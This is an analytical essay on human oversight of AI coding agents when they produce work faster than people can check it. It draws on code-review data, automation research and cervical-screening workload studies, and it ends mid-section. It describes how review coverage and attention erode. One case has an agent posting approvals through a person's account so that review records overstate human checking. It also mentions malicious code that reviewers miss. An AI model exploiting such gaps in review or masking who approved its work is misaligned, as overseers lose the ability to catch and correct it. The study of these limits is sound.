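# Human overseers who can understand an AI system's work but cannot match its speed

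## What it means to understand a machine's work without being able to match it

Human oversight of an AI system means giving a person, the overseer, the job of noticing and stopping errors or harm in the system's work. Suppose a programmer oversees an AI system that writes software. She can read any line it writes and explain what it does, but reading and testing 2,000 lines with care takes her an eight-hour working day, and the system delivers that many every ten minutes. At the end of the first day, she has finished one batch and 47 more are waiting. She could understand all of the waiting code, but checking it would take her more than nine working weeks.

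The numbers are invented, but they illustrate a real reversal. Osmani (2026) observes in *Agentic Code Review* that code review, in which a colleague reads a change before it goes into the product, used to work because senior engineers happened to read code faster than junior engineers could write it. A machine now writes a thousand lines in less time than Osmani needs to read a paragraph, while people read no faster than before.

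The machines discussed here are AI agents, which carry out a task over many steps using tools such as a command line or a browser. People mostly review an agent's work through permission prompts and pull requests. In a permission prompt, the agent asks a person to approve one action, such as deleting a file, before it runs. A pull request is a proposed change to a shared body of code, which others can review before someone merges it. Both depend on a person keeping up with the agent, and at least one widely used product is already moving away from the prompts. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of permission prompts, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of those actions were probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. Since August 2026, Anthropic has been making an automated check the default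 instead. The product's documentation, *Choose a permission mode*, describes a second model that reviews actions in the user's place.

It is easier to measure how much agents can do unattended than how much they actually do. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that, in tests by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, the best public models succeed half the time on tasks with checkable answers that would take a skilled person up to 27 hours. On METR's largely software tasks, the length of task they can complete at that success rate is doubling about every 3.6 months. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that, according to OpenAI, its agents finish 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help.

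Anthropic merged about 2,500 code changes a day in May and more than 30,000 a day in September (Anthropic, 2026). The company's chart, which Willison (2026) reproduces in *Redesigning source control at Anthropic*, shows around 1,000 per weekday at the start of the year. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026), a February study, found that in ordinary use Claude Code typically worked for about 45 seconds before it stopped, and only the longest one in a thousand stretches passed 45 minutes. That study predates the automated check, which Anthropic now promotes as a way to leave agents running for hours.

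### Producing, comprehending and checking

"Understand" covers at least three abilities. Producing is doing the task oneself to an acceptable standard. Comprehending is reading the work and saying what it states or does. Checking is finding out whether the work is correct and does what its user wanted.

Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes shows that understanding and checking a piece of work can be much easier than producing it. If you multiply together all the primes on any finite list and add one, dividing the result by any prime on the list leaves a remainder of one, so its prime factors must all be missing from the list. A bright twelve-year-old can follow this proof and check that it is right, but very few people would have found it.

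Someone can understand every sentence of a document and still miss a problem with it. Suppose a tenant reads a whole lease and could paraphrase all of it, but the lease gives no date by which the landlord must return the deposit. The tenant could reread it many times without noticing the omission, because nothing in the text points to it. To notice it, the tenant must already have some idea of what a lease should contain.

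Most software is more like the lease than Euclid's proof, which contains everything a checker needs. A function that deletes customer records after thirty days may be easy to read, but a reader can't tell from the code whether thirty days is right. That depends on the law, on what the company promised its customers, and on whether another program needs the records for longer.

Engineers who work with agents have made a similar distinction. Wang (2026), in *How the Claude Code team does code review*, calls "did a human read the code?" an imprecise proxy for the better question of what could go wrong with a change and which check would catch it. The team has an interest in saying so because it has moved most of its code reading to machines. Claude writes about 90% of Claude Code's own code, and Wang describes line-by-line human review at that volume as extremely difficult, perhaps impossible.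 But the lease example supports the same point and doesn't depend on Anthropic's account.

The programmer in the opening case understands everything she reads, but real reviewers are less sure that they do. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) describes a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in which only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey, and confidence is a poor measure of comprehension. Still, it would be rash to assume that real reviewers understand everything they read.

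### Too slow, too unskilled or too poorly informed

An overseer can fail for lack of speed, skill or information, which are largely separate problems. The programmer with 47 batches waiting is too slow. A new graduate with a week to review a single change may lack the skill to see that two operations will corrupt each other's data if they run at the same time. An experienced engineer with a free afternoon may have the finished code but lack information about what the user asked for.

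Switching the machine off for a few months would show the difference between these shortfalls. The slow overseer would catch up. The graduate would be no better at spotting the flaw unless she spent the time studying, and the engineer still wouldn't have seen the request.

Someone who understands a machine's work but can't match its pace lacks only speed at first, but will probably come to understand the work less over time. Osmani notes that reviewers used to learn how a whole system fitted together as a side effect of reading one another's changes, and Wang lists this shared knowledge as one of the two functions of code review. A person who stops reading most changes stops gaining that knowledge. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports the Claude Code team's claim that nobody keeps a complete mental model of its codebase, and describes a pull request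 that went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight. Large codebases probably became too big for any one person to understand well before agents arrived, so the claim is partly about size. But a team that merges changes faster than it reads them will know less of its own product each month.

Overseers may also lose skill. A person with nine weeks of reading to do has no time to write anything. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged, and that one of the company's engineers had not written a line in five months. Whether such a person's judgment suffers is an empirical question, though people have worried for decades that unused skills fade. Both losses would also slow review, since a reviewer who has lost track of the work must catch up before checking anything.

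### Wiener on criticism that comes too late

In a December 1959 lecture, Norbert Wiener argued that a machine's speed alone could defeat human control. Wiener was the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. He disputed the popular belief that a machine, because people made it, must remain under their control and open to their interference at any time. The lecture was published as *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960).

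Wiener accepted that people may eventually be able to comprehend the behaviour of any machine they can build, but nothing guarantees that they will do so in less time than the machine takes to act, or within any given number of years. Machines already worked faster and more precisely than people over a limited range of operations, so they could outdo people at a task without being any cleverer. People might then understand how a machine had done a task only long after it was over. They would keep the right to criticise the machine, but their criticism might have no effect "until long after it is relevant". Wiener concluded that human understanding must develop in step with the machine's performance if it is to ward off a disaster.

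Wiener's example was a program that played checkers. Its designers fixed the list of factors it could consider, and the program adjusted the weight of each by going over past games. After ten to twenty hours of play, it could beat the person who had programmed it. Wiener still rated the brain far above such machines in the higher areas of logic, and expected that for a long time there would be some level at which the brain stayed ahead. But he worried that person and machine operated on "two distinct time scales" and did not work together well. He expected this difficulty wherever two controllers of very different speeds act jointly, whichever is faster.

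Wiener argued that this may happen but did not measure how often it does. The frequency must depend on how long a check takes and whether the work can wait for it.

### Bainbridge on the operator's impossible task

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, approached the problem through chemical plants and flight decks, where people already monitored automatic controllers. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), she pointed out that engineers install an automatic controller because it does the job better than the operator, and then ask the operator to make sure it is doing the job properly.

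To check that an automated system is working properly, the operator must first know what proper behaviour looks like. This is hard enough in a batch process, where the correct values change as the batch proceeds, and it calls for special training or special displays. If engineers can fully specify the decisions, a computer can make them more quickly than a person, taking in more dimensions and applying more exact criteria. Bainbridge argued that even an operator who knows what proper behaviour looks like therefore cannot check in real time that the computer is following its rules. The operator can only judge, at what she called a meta-level, whether the decisions seem acceptable. She called this "an impossible task" when the plant uses a computer precisely because human judgment was not good enough for these decisions, since it is then unclear whose decision should stand if the operator and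 the computer disagree.

The argument that a human can't check the machine's work in real time depends on the machine's speed and the number of things it weighs. This seems sound for a plant, where the process doesn't pause. A pull request does pause, so the programmer can spend all day on any single change, but she can't check the whole stream of changes as they arrive. She is also worse off than Bainbridge's operator in one respect, because his computer had exact rules to follow, while an agent working from a loosely worded request gives her no such standard to check against.

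The last step, about competence, is weaker. Companies also buy machines because they are fast or cheap, and an operator who could never have computed the valve settings may still be right that the tank is too hot.

Bainbridge argued that if a person must follow the details of a computer's decisions, the computer has to make them by methods and at a rate the person can follow, even where that is technically less efficient. She also cited an experiment by A. R. Ephrath in which a computer aid made overall performance worse, because the operators kept making the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer.

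Her five-page paper became a standard reference. In a 2017 tribute also called *Ironies of Automation*, Strauch counted about 1,800 scholarly works that had cited it by late 2016, and judged that the problems she raised were still unresolved. Strauch, who had retired from the US National Transportation Safety Board, drew on accident investigations as well as research.

### The argument in five premises

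Put together with later research on skill and attention, these ideas yield an argument against relying on people who read what machines produce:

1. Work arrives faster than people can check it. Let G be the arrival rate, the number of items needing a check that the machine produces per hour, and H the checking capacity, the number that the available people can check with care per hour. There is a speed gap whenever G is greater than H.
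2. Comprehending a piece of work is not the same as checking it.
3. People who only read judge less well than people who also produce, and they lose skill over time.
4. Attention to a usually reliable machine fades.
5. Intervention often comes too late to prevent the harm.

Therefore, oversight by reading weakens as machines speed up.

The claims that machines work faster than people can check (1) and that people intervene late (5) are about speed. The claims that understanding work is not enough to check it (2) and that people who only read the work judge it less well (3) are about competence, and would hold even if the machine worked at a human pace. The claim that attention fades (4) is about neither, since a skilled person with plenty of time can still stop paying attention.

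Each premise lowers a different factor in a rough estimate of the share of bad work an overseer stops. That share is the coverage (the share of items a person checks) times the hit rate (the share of bad items among those checked that the person catches) times the share of those catches that come in time. The programmer covers one batch in 48. If she picks batches at random, she stops about 2% of the bad ones, even if she never misses an error and never acts too late. With a gap that wide, premise 1 is almost enough on its own to establish the conclusion.

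The gap is probably much narrower in ordinary companies. In the survey that Kerner describes, 45% of respondents named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software, but half reported that pull requests per developer had risen by at least 25%, which is far from 48 to one. A company in that position might close the gap by hiring more reviewers. They could then look at every change, and how many errors they caught would depend on their competence and attention.

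## What gives way when work arrives faster than people can check it

When the arrival rate G stays far above the checking capacity H, hiring a few more reviewers is unlikely to close the gap. Unchecked work can pile up by G − H items an hour. Reviewers can instead let some items through unread and check only H/G of them, or they can look at every item but spend only H/G of the time a careful check takes on each.

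Suppose agents write 4,000 lines of code an hour and a careful reader can read 300. If she keeps reading carefully, then in an eight-hour day she reads 2,400 of the 32,000 lines they write, or 7.5%. The remaining 29,600 would take her about 99 hours, or more than twelve working days. If she insists on reading every line, she has 0.9 seconds for each one instead of 12.

A backlog is the safest of these outcomes. If no change can go live without a careful check, the agents can deliver only 300 useful lines an hour, so the company keeps its oversight and loses their extra speed. But a queue is easier to notice than a poor check, so there is steady pressure to shorten the queue by skipping or hurrying checks. Queues also form before G reaches H, because work arrives unevenly. In the simplest textbook model with random arrivals, a reviewer who is busy 90% of the time has about eight items waiting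 on average, and one who is busy 95% of the time has about eighteen.

### How fast careful reading goes

The 4,000 lines are invented, but people have measured reading speeds. In a formal software inspection, engineers first study a piece of code, then go through it together looking for errors. According to *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* (2007), the usual advice is to spend no more than two hours on a module of 200 to 400 lines, or roughly 100 to 200 lines an hour. *Inspection and Test Process Integration Based on Explicit Test Prioritization Strategies* (2013) reports faster speeds, which it describes as normal in industry: about 630 lines an hour in one project, and 550 and 685 in two earlier runs. Those counts included blank lines and comments, and checklists directed each inspector to certain parts of the code.

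A rate of 300 lines an hour is faster than recommended but slower than some reviewers read in practice. The choice of rate doesn't change the result much. The reader would cover 5% of the agents' output at 200 lines an hour and about 16% at 630.

Even a careful check misses some errors. *Sarbanes-Oxley* (2008), a paper on errors in financial spreadsheets, estimates that even several rounds of code inspection find only about 90% of errors. It also cites an analysis by Weller of more than 6,000 inspections, in which teams of four found between 29% and 108% more errors than teams of three. A manager can assign more people to each item to catch more errors, but the staff as a whole can then check fewer items.

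Reviewers in software companies already appear stretched. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites 2025 data from Faros AI, which sells tools for measuring engineering teams, on more than 10,000 developers. Teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more pull requests, the average pull request grew by 154%, and review time rose by 91%. These teams were therefore merging about five times as much code. Because pull requests grew more than review time did, reviewers were probably giving each line less time, although the review figure may include time spent waiting.

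Giving reviewers their own AI tools has not clearly helped them keep up. In a survey of 2,590 people at a large software company, those who used AI to review code reported no less difficulty keeping up, according to *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026).

### Changes that nobody reads

Most of the evidence on skipped reviews comes from GitHub, where developers host code and keep a public record of each pull request. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests that agents had opened in popular projects. It found no recorded review for 61.4% of them. AI agents alone reviewed 22.7%, people and agents together reviewed 12%, and people alone reviewed 3.9%.

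The same data suggest that people don't neglect agents' work in particular. In projects where the researchers could compare the two, a person took part in reviewing 30.1% of agent-written changes and 30.8% of human-written ones, so the low overall figure has a lot to do with which projects use agents. But people took part differently. About a quarter of their comments on agents' changes were instructions to an agent, such as telling it to fix a failing test, compared with under 2% of their comments on human-written changes.

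Such records don't show how much silent reading goes on. If a maintainer studies a change, finds nothing wrong and merges it without comment, the record looks the same as if she had never opened the file. Duma and colleagues had to count both cases as unreviewed.

Visible signs of review also vary by agent. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) describes a manual inspection of 364 merged pull requests from AI agents, 79.1% of which showed no sign that a reviewer had asked for changes or made any. Such signs appeared in 29 of 49 pull requests from GitHub's Copilot agent and in one of 167 from OpenAI's Codex.

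That large apparent difference in scrutiny may come partly from whose account the agent uses. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) explains that Copilot opens pull requests from its own bot account, while Codex's appear under the developer's. A developer may well have read and corrected Codex's work before opening the pull request, and the public record would not include that review.

Studies of how the type of change matters mostly measure what people accept, which is only loosely related to what they read. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) examined 9,428 agent pull requests in Python projects and found that developers generally merged narrow, well-defined changes more often than changes that required knowledge of the wider project. People seem to accept documentation especially readily. According to *Who Writes the Docs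 in SE 3.0?* (2026), they accepted about 87% of agents' line edits on average, and in about a third of cases deleted nothing from the files afterwards.

Light review of small, clear changes may be sensible. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners, who said they based their review effort on a pull request's scope, explanation and testing, and on whether someone would take responsibility for it afterwards. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues compared 2,275 merged agent changes with as many human ones and found that the agents' changes were about as likely to introduce bugs, or less likely. Reviewing a smaller share of changes does less harm when few of the unreviewed ones are bad.

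### Is review getting better or worse?

Two groups of researchers have reached opposite conclusions about the trend. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) compared the earlier and later reviews of 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent pull requests between January and July 2025. Approvals rose from 30.1% of reviews to 36.8%. The average number of comments on specific lines fell by 22% between the first tenth of a person's reviews and the last tenth. The median wait for a review rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5.

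Yu and colleagues think reviewers under a growing workload had got used to approving. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over the same months, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general. But the researchers had no measure of the code's quality. The agents probably improved during those months, in which case some of the extra approvals were deserved.

By contrast, *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that the share of merged agent-written changes with no human review fell from more than half in mid-2025 to about 14% by early 2026. That was about the same as the share for human-written changes.

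Both trends could be real. Yu and colleagues' data end in July 2025, about when the improvement that Agarwal and colleagues found begins. The two groups also measured different things, since Agarwal and colleagues measured coverage, while Yu and colleagues measured what people did after opening a review, which has more to do with the hit rate. Reviewers could be looking at more of the agents' changes but checking each one less carefully.

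Deciding who counts as a reviewer is also difficult. Agarwal and colleagues found that for 40.1% of agent pull requests, the only person who examined the change was the developer who had set the agent to work. The comparable share for human-written pull requests was 21.5%. Agents' work gets more independent review than human work if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, but less if she counts as the author. Neither choice is unreasonable, since she didn't write the code but did ask for it and may want it merged.

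Not all the evidence clearly shows scrutiny fading. Rahman and colleagues cite an analysis by Zhong and colleagues of 278,790 review conversations, in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code. The extra rounds could mean that reviewers took more care, or just that there were more mistakes to fix.

### Approvals that may have no reader

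Even a recorded approval from a named person doesn't prove that the person looked at the work. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) describes twelve weeks at Bashi AI, a London startup that builds software for credit funds, where Manji is technical lead of a three-person engineering team. The company was preparing for a security audit and required someone other than the author to approve each change before it was merged into the main code. Excluding routine updates by a bot, all 263 merges between 3 and 16 October 2026 met the rule. For 71 of them (27%), the only valid approval came from a coding agent that had submitted it through Manji's account.

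The team meant the process to work this way. One agent session both reviewed an engineer's pull request and submitted the approval, usually through a script that first confirmed that the automated checks had passed. Sometimes the session passed on Manji's decision, and sometimes Manji left the decision to the session. Nobody recorded which, so nobody can now establish whether a person decided in the 71 cases, though a person probably did in some of them. GitHub's record shows 263 ordinary approvals, and anyone calculating coverage from it would get 100%.

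Not all the approvals from the two engineers' accounts involved a full reading either. One engineer had review agents read the code and draft the review, then checked the agents' findings before posting it. Asked on a five-point scale whether they read and understood every changed line in agents' work, that engineer answered 3 and the other 4.

One small startup can't show how common this is, but any agent with access to a person's account could produce the same record. Manji also notes that GitHub now allows Copilot's approvals to count towards the number a project requires. Where they do count, recorded coverage of 100% may mean very little.

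### Less time for each item

People who insist on checking everything must hurry, and hurried readers usually find fewer errors. *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* cites Russell's 1991 measurements, in which inspectors found errors in 3.7% of lines when they read code at 150 lines an hour, 1.5% at 450 lines an hour, and 0.8% at 750. If teams went faster through code they expected to be clean, part of this drop reflects better code rather than worse reading.

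A small radiology experiment avoided that problem by assigning the scans at random. Five radiologists each read 12 CT scans of the abdomen and pelvis at their normal speed and another 12, of similar difficulty, twice as fast. They made 6 major misses in the 60 scans they read at normal speed and 16 in the 60 they read at double speed (P = .032). Four of the five did worse at the faster speed.

Cervical screening is a closer parallel to overseeing AI, because screeners already look at material that a machine has picked out for them. A cytotechnologist, the laboratory specialist who screens Pap tests, examines a slide under a microscope for abnormal cells that might lead to cancer. With the ThinPrep Imaging System, a computer first scans the slide and selects 22 small areas, called fields of view. If the screener sees nothing abnormal in them, she can report the slide as negative. Otherwise,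 she must do a full manual review, which means examining the whole slide.

*Increasing Cytotechnologist Workload Above 100 Slides Per Day* (Elsheikh, Kirkpatrick and colleagues, 2010) tested how fast people could screen slides without losing accuracy. Three screeners at a laboratory in Indianapolis, with 2.5, 7.5 and 18.5 years of experience, screened 9,667 slides in eight weeks. They worked at their usual pace for three weeks, then as fast as they felt was safe for another three. For the last two weeks, the researchers asked each of them to aim for a pace about 15% faster still. Other staff rescreened every slide.

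The screeners' average workload rose from 87.8 slides a day to 118.5, and their average time per slide fell from 5.0 minutes to 3.7. The share of slides given a full manual review fell from 25.2% to 20.1%. The false-negative fraction, roughly the share of abnormal slides that a screener passed as normal, rose from 3.8% to 7.0%.

That rise is based on 11 misses in the first phase and 21 in the last, and could be due to chance (P = .08). An earlier study suggested that rescreening catches only about 30% of misses, so Elsheikh and colleagues also tripled the counts and got a P value below .01. But tripling the counts adds no evidence, so the P value of .08 is more reliable.

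The screeners also reported fewer abnormal slides, though the published numbers conflict on how many fewer. The paper gives a fall from 10.4% of slides to 8.3%, but the same table lists 300 abnormal slides for the last phase, which would be 9.7% of the 3,107 examined. The three screeners' separate counts add up to 267, or 8.6%. This last figure is the most trustworthy, because each screener's count matches the percentage beside it. The fall is unlikely to be chance if the total was 267 (P is about .02), but it easily could be if the total was 300 (P is about .3).

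The screeners reported that they had stopped taking a quick look outside the selected fields and were ignoring subtle clues that would normally have led them to examine the whole slide. The faster they worked, they said, the more evidence they needed to call a cell atypical. Laboratory results fit their account. Among the slides they did call atypical, the share that tested positive for high-risk strains of HPV, the virus that causes most cervical cancers, rose from 47.6% to 58.6%, as one would expect if they were now flagging only the clearer cases.

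The screeners set themselves quotas, though nobody had imposed any, and two of them used timers. They stopped taking difficult cases to colleagues because it took too long. Sometimes they couldn't tell whether the yeast they had noticed was on the slide in front of them or on one from two slides earlier. They felt guilty about thinking less about the patients, and said they could not work at that speed routinely.

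A second team, Levi and colleagues, repeated the design with three other screeners and a competing machine that selects ten fields per slide. Elsheikh's *Productivity and Quality Assurance in the Era of Automated Screening Task Force* reports that output rose from 76.7 to 114.1 slides a day, full manual reviews fell from 38% of slides to 19%, and abnormal findings fell from 15.5% to 10.5%. The two experiments involved only six people in total, over six to eight weeks. Those in Indianapolis also knew that someone would rescreen their slides, which may have made them less careful.

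### Skipping compared with hurrying

These figures allow a rough comparison that the researchers did not make. Suppose 118.5 slides arrive each day for one of the Indianapolis screeners. If she keeps to her usual pace and leaves the rest unscreened, she screens 74% of them and should find about 74% of the abnormal slides she would have found by screening them all carefully. If she hurries through every slide, she finds about 83% of those abnormal slides.

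| Faster reading | Share found by skipping | Share found by hurrying |
|---|---|---|
| Cervical slides, Indianapolis (87.8 to 118.5 a day) | 74% | 83% |
| Cervical slides, second experiment (76.7 to 114.1 a day) | 67% | 68% |
| Russell's code inspections (150 to 750 lines an hour) | 20% | 22% |

Each percentage is a share of what a careful check of everything would have found, and the calculation assumes that people skip items at random. On these figures, hurrying is never worse than skipping, but it is often only as good. A reader who goes through code five times as fast covers five times as much in an hour but finds roughly the same number of errors.

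But skipping items and hurrying through them have different consequences. The laboratory knows that an unread slide still needs screening, but if a screener hurries and misses something, the patient gets a negative result and nobody has a reason to look again. Nor does anyone have a reason to recheck a pull request that someone has approved after a glance. Skipping also lets reviewers choose the riskiest items for careful reading, which should work better than choosing at random.

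### The legal limit on slides

US law limits how fast cervical screeners may work, a rare case of a government trying to keep G below H. *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers* (Paxton, 2010) traces the limit to a 1987 *Wall Street Journal* report on laboratories that gave screeners an incentive to rush. A 1988 federal law led to a maximum of 100 slides in an eight-hour day. The limit is proportional, so someone who screens for four hours may examine 50. If inspectors find that a screener has exceeded the limit, the laboratory must rescreen all of that day's slides.

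Machine assistance made it harder to count slides against the daily limit of 100. When the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the ThinPrep system in 2003, it allowed 200 slides a day. In 2010 the FDA explained how to reconcile the two numbers. A slide counts as half if the screener looks only at the selected fields, as one if it gets only a full manual review, and as one and a half if it gets both. A screener who never needs a full review can therefore examine 200 slides a day and stay within the limit.

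Specialists objected that this was far too many. Elsheikh calculated that 200 slides in eight hours leaves 144 seconds for each. Handling the slide and using the computer take 91 of those seconds, leaving 53 seconds for 22 fields, or 2.4 seconds a field. The evidence behind the limit was also weak. No one in the manufacturer's trial had screened 230 slides in a day, the highest average given for any screener. That figure came from someone who screened for less than five hours a day, and the company had scaled the results up to eight.

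A task force of the American Society of Cytopathology, chaired by Elsheikh, reviewed the research and called the limits "extremely high". It proposed in *American society of cytopathology workload recommendations for automated pap test screening* (Elsheikh, Austin and colleagues, 2013) that the average in a laboratory should not exceed 70 slides a day by the FDA's method of counting, with at most seven hours of screening.

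The Indianapolis experiment counted every slide as one, but the FDA's method does not. Under the FDA's method, the screeners' usual pace was about 66 slides a day, just within the task force's recommendation, and their fastest was about 83. The law would have allowed them to work at that fastest pace every day, even though they said they could not sustain it and they found fewer abnormal slides at that speed.

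### Are faster readers always worse?

Some laboratory directors think a limit of 100 slides a day is too strict. Robert Bredt, a pathologist who inspected laboratories, told Paxton that these directors believe some screeners do better at higher rates "because they get into a rhythm". Ann Moriarty, who chaired a committee on cytology at the College of American Pathologists and later served on the task force, thought workload limits had done a lot to improve screening, but she also said the original numbers had no scientific backing.

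Radiology offers more reasons for doubt. Experienced radiologists are both faster and more accurate than trainees, so comparing different people can make speed itself look helpful. Extra time does not always help the same person either. In some laboratory tests with chest X-rays, readers did about as well with four seconds as with unlimited time. They found obvious cancers in a fraction of a second and sometimes missed subtle ones however long they looked. In another laboratory search task, forcing people to slow down had no apparent effect on their errors. When trainees notice something late in reading a scan, it is also more likely to be a false alarm than a real finding.

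Evidence from ordinary practice is hard to interpret. At one remote-reading service, radiologists averaged about 13 examinations an hour in shifts that contained an error and 11 in shifts that didn't. But a busier shift has more chances to contain an error, and the rates in the two groups overlapped heavily. In 2022, a group of radiologists and vision scientists reviewed this research and concluded that there was too little evidence to support any limit on speed, workload or hours. They accepted that accuracy must suffer at some point, but no one had found where, and they thought an arbitrary limit could do harm by leaving scans unread.

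The conclusion that nobody knows where to set a limit for all radiologists is weaker than it may sound, because it is compatible with the finding that most of them miss more when they double their own speed. An overseer's speed is also best judged against her own normal pace, since faster output from AI agents does not make her more expert.

### Does checking fade, or does it stop?

*The Responsibility Vacuum* (Romanchuk and Bondar, 2026), which introduced G and H in this setting, argues that checking gets worse by degrees when G first exceeds H. But once G passes some multiple τ of H, each decision gets less time than a person needs to understand it, and the paper argues that checking then fails completely. Reviewers go on approving, but they rely on signs such as a passed automated test, which Romanchuk and Bondar think draws attention away from the work itself. They call the change "a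 phase transition in the decision regime, not a gradual loss of quality".

The paper offers no measurements and says none are needed, because the argument depends only on τ existing, not on its value. The argument applies only where each decision needs its own human approval, nobody is responsible for whole batches, and the organisation favours speed over depth. It covers only decisions that are irreversible or have serious consequences if wrong.

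Much of the conclusion follows from the definitions. Romanchuk and Bondar say that a person has the capacity to check a decision only if she can, in the time available, understand it well enough to be responsible for it. This requirement has a cut-off, like the pass mark in an exam, so someone who falls just short fails it completely, even though she may still catch many errors.

This may well be right about who can fairly take the blame, since it would be odd to hold a reviewer fully responsible for a change that she had nine seconds to read. But the data on how many errors people catch show a gradual decline as the pace rises. In the Indianapolis experiment, the share of slides that screeners reported as abnormal went from 10.4% to 9.2% to 8.6% over the three phases. Inspectors in Russell's study still found errors at five times the slowest speed.

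Code review provides similar evidence. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) re-examined the 400 GitHub reviewers and found that their rising approval rate fitted a straight line better than a series of sudden steps. The comments that reviewers still wrote were about as specific as before, which would be surprising if they had stopped reading.

In the screening research, any workload threshold seems to mark the start of a gradual decline in accuracy, with no sign yet of a sudden collapse. In studies that Elsheikh summarises, workload made no difference to accuracy below about 60 slides a day. Above about 103, the machine no longer helped people find the more serious abnormalities.

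This evidence can't rule out a sudden drop in hit rate at higher speeds. The screeners sped up by about a third, and Russell's fastest inspectors were five times as fast as the slowest, but the agents in the worked example work 13 times as fast as their reader. At 0.9 seconds a line, she could not take in most of the code, and it would hardly matter whether her hit rate had fallen to almost zero gradually or suddenly.

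Averages can also hide sudden changes in individuals. If many reviewers give up abruptly but at different times, their combined record will still show a gradual decline. The Indianapolis screeners dropped one step altogether when they stopped looking outside the selected fields. And for some of Manji's 71 approvals, a person may have stopped reading completely.

If review gets gradually worse as work arrives faster, an extra reviewer always helps a little. If it collapses once work passes a certain rate, an extra reviewer achieves nothing beyond that point unless the company hires enough others to keep up. The company would then do better to slow the agents down or, as Romanchuk and Bondar recommend, make someone responsible for whole batches of changes.

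## Is checking easier than producing?

A slow overseer can still keep up if checking the work takes her far less time than doing it would. Many problems have answers that are hard to find but quick to confirm. Finding the two prime factors of 8,051 by hand takes a while, but anyone can multiply 83 by 97 to confirm them. Someone who needs half an hour to fill in a sudoku can confirm a finished one in a minute or two by looking for repeats in its 27 rows, columns and boxes.

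Problems like these belong to NP, roughly the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed answer quickly. P is the class for which it can also find an answer quickly. "Quickly" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Most researchers believe that NP contains problems that are not in P, though nobody has proved it. If they are right, then for some problems a computer can check an answer quickly but no method can find one quickly.

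### The case for easy checking

In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* (Leike, 2023), Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, argued that evaluating work is easier than generating it in many fields. Spectators who could never play a sport professionally can still tell who is winning. If they couldn't, Leike suggested, there would be no professional athletes, because nobody would know who was good. Customers can work out which smartphone they prefer without being able to build one. A programmer who is told that a certain line fails on a certain input can confirm the bug much more easily than she could have found it.

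Leike's larger aim was to hand AI safety research itself over to AI systems. People might not solve its hardest problems in the time they have, but if they can recognise a good solution, they can let the systems search for one.

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI systems from human feedback, bases his case that checking is easier than producing more on everyday experience than on computer science. Reviewing a scientific paper is easier than writing one. Investigators often catch a fraud with a tiny fraction of the effort that went into it. People can tell that a program is useful to them without being able to write it. Christiano thinks these cases are good evidence about AI because they come from situations in which people already delegate work. For delegation to work, a meaningful chance of catching each fraud is often enough.

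Both allow that the rule has exceptions. Leike mentioned that encrypting a message is much easier than breaking the encryption, and doubted that anyone has a good way to tell which economic policies work.

### Wentworth's objection

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, thinks the comparison with NP proves much less than it seems to, because NP is by definition the class of problems whose answers are easy to check. The comparison therefore shows only that checking is easier than solving when checking is easy. Outside NP, checking can be harder than solving.

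Wentworth's example is a computer program that eventually halts. Writing one is trivial, since it can just print "hello" and stop. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can decide, for every program, whether it halts. Even short programs can be hard to judge. A few lines of code can go through the even numbers above two and stop at the first that is not the sum of two primes. Determining whether this program halts would settle Goldbach's conjecture, which mathematicians have been unable to prove or disprove for more than 250 years.

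Christiano replies that an overseer only has to judge the program in front of her, not every possible program, and she can reject it if it is unclear. If she asks for a program that halts and gets the one about sums of primes, she can ask for something simpler. He compares this with asking for a pile of sand more than six inches tall. It is hard to say whether a pile of 6.0000001 inches qualifies, but one can always ask for a taller pile.

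This seems to answer the halting example, but it works only if the overseer notices that something is unclear. Sometimes she overlooks a flaw and feels sure about the work, so she doesn't think to reject it. A commenter on Wentworth's *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024) draws this distinction and expects a good reviewer to be wrongly confident only rarely.

Wentworth and Christiano disagree most about work designed to mislead. Wentworth argues that writing secure software is easier than verifying that software is secure, because the verifier has to rule out every vulnerability. He adds that reviewing papers seems easy only because nobody expects reviewers to find every problem, and that almost nobody would feel competent to review if missing one carried a death sentence. Christiano answers that nobody would feel competent to write papers under that rule either.

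Christiano accepts that an attacker can hide a flaw in one place while the defender has to search everywhere, but he thinks a flaw is usually easy to confirm once someone points to it. He looked at results from the Underhanded C Contest, in which programmers hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code, and thought laypeople could recognise the tricks fairly quickly when someone pointed them out. Wentworth objects that people would mostly miss flaws that are too hard to recognise, so a shortage of known examples is weak evidence that such flaws are rare.

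Christiano's best answer is that in some fields people can find out who was right. If two experts disagree about whether a program has a security hole, one of them can attack it. A lot of other work can't be tested this way.

### Better than doing it yourself

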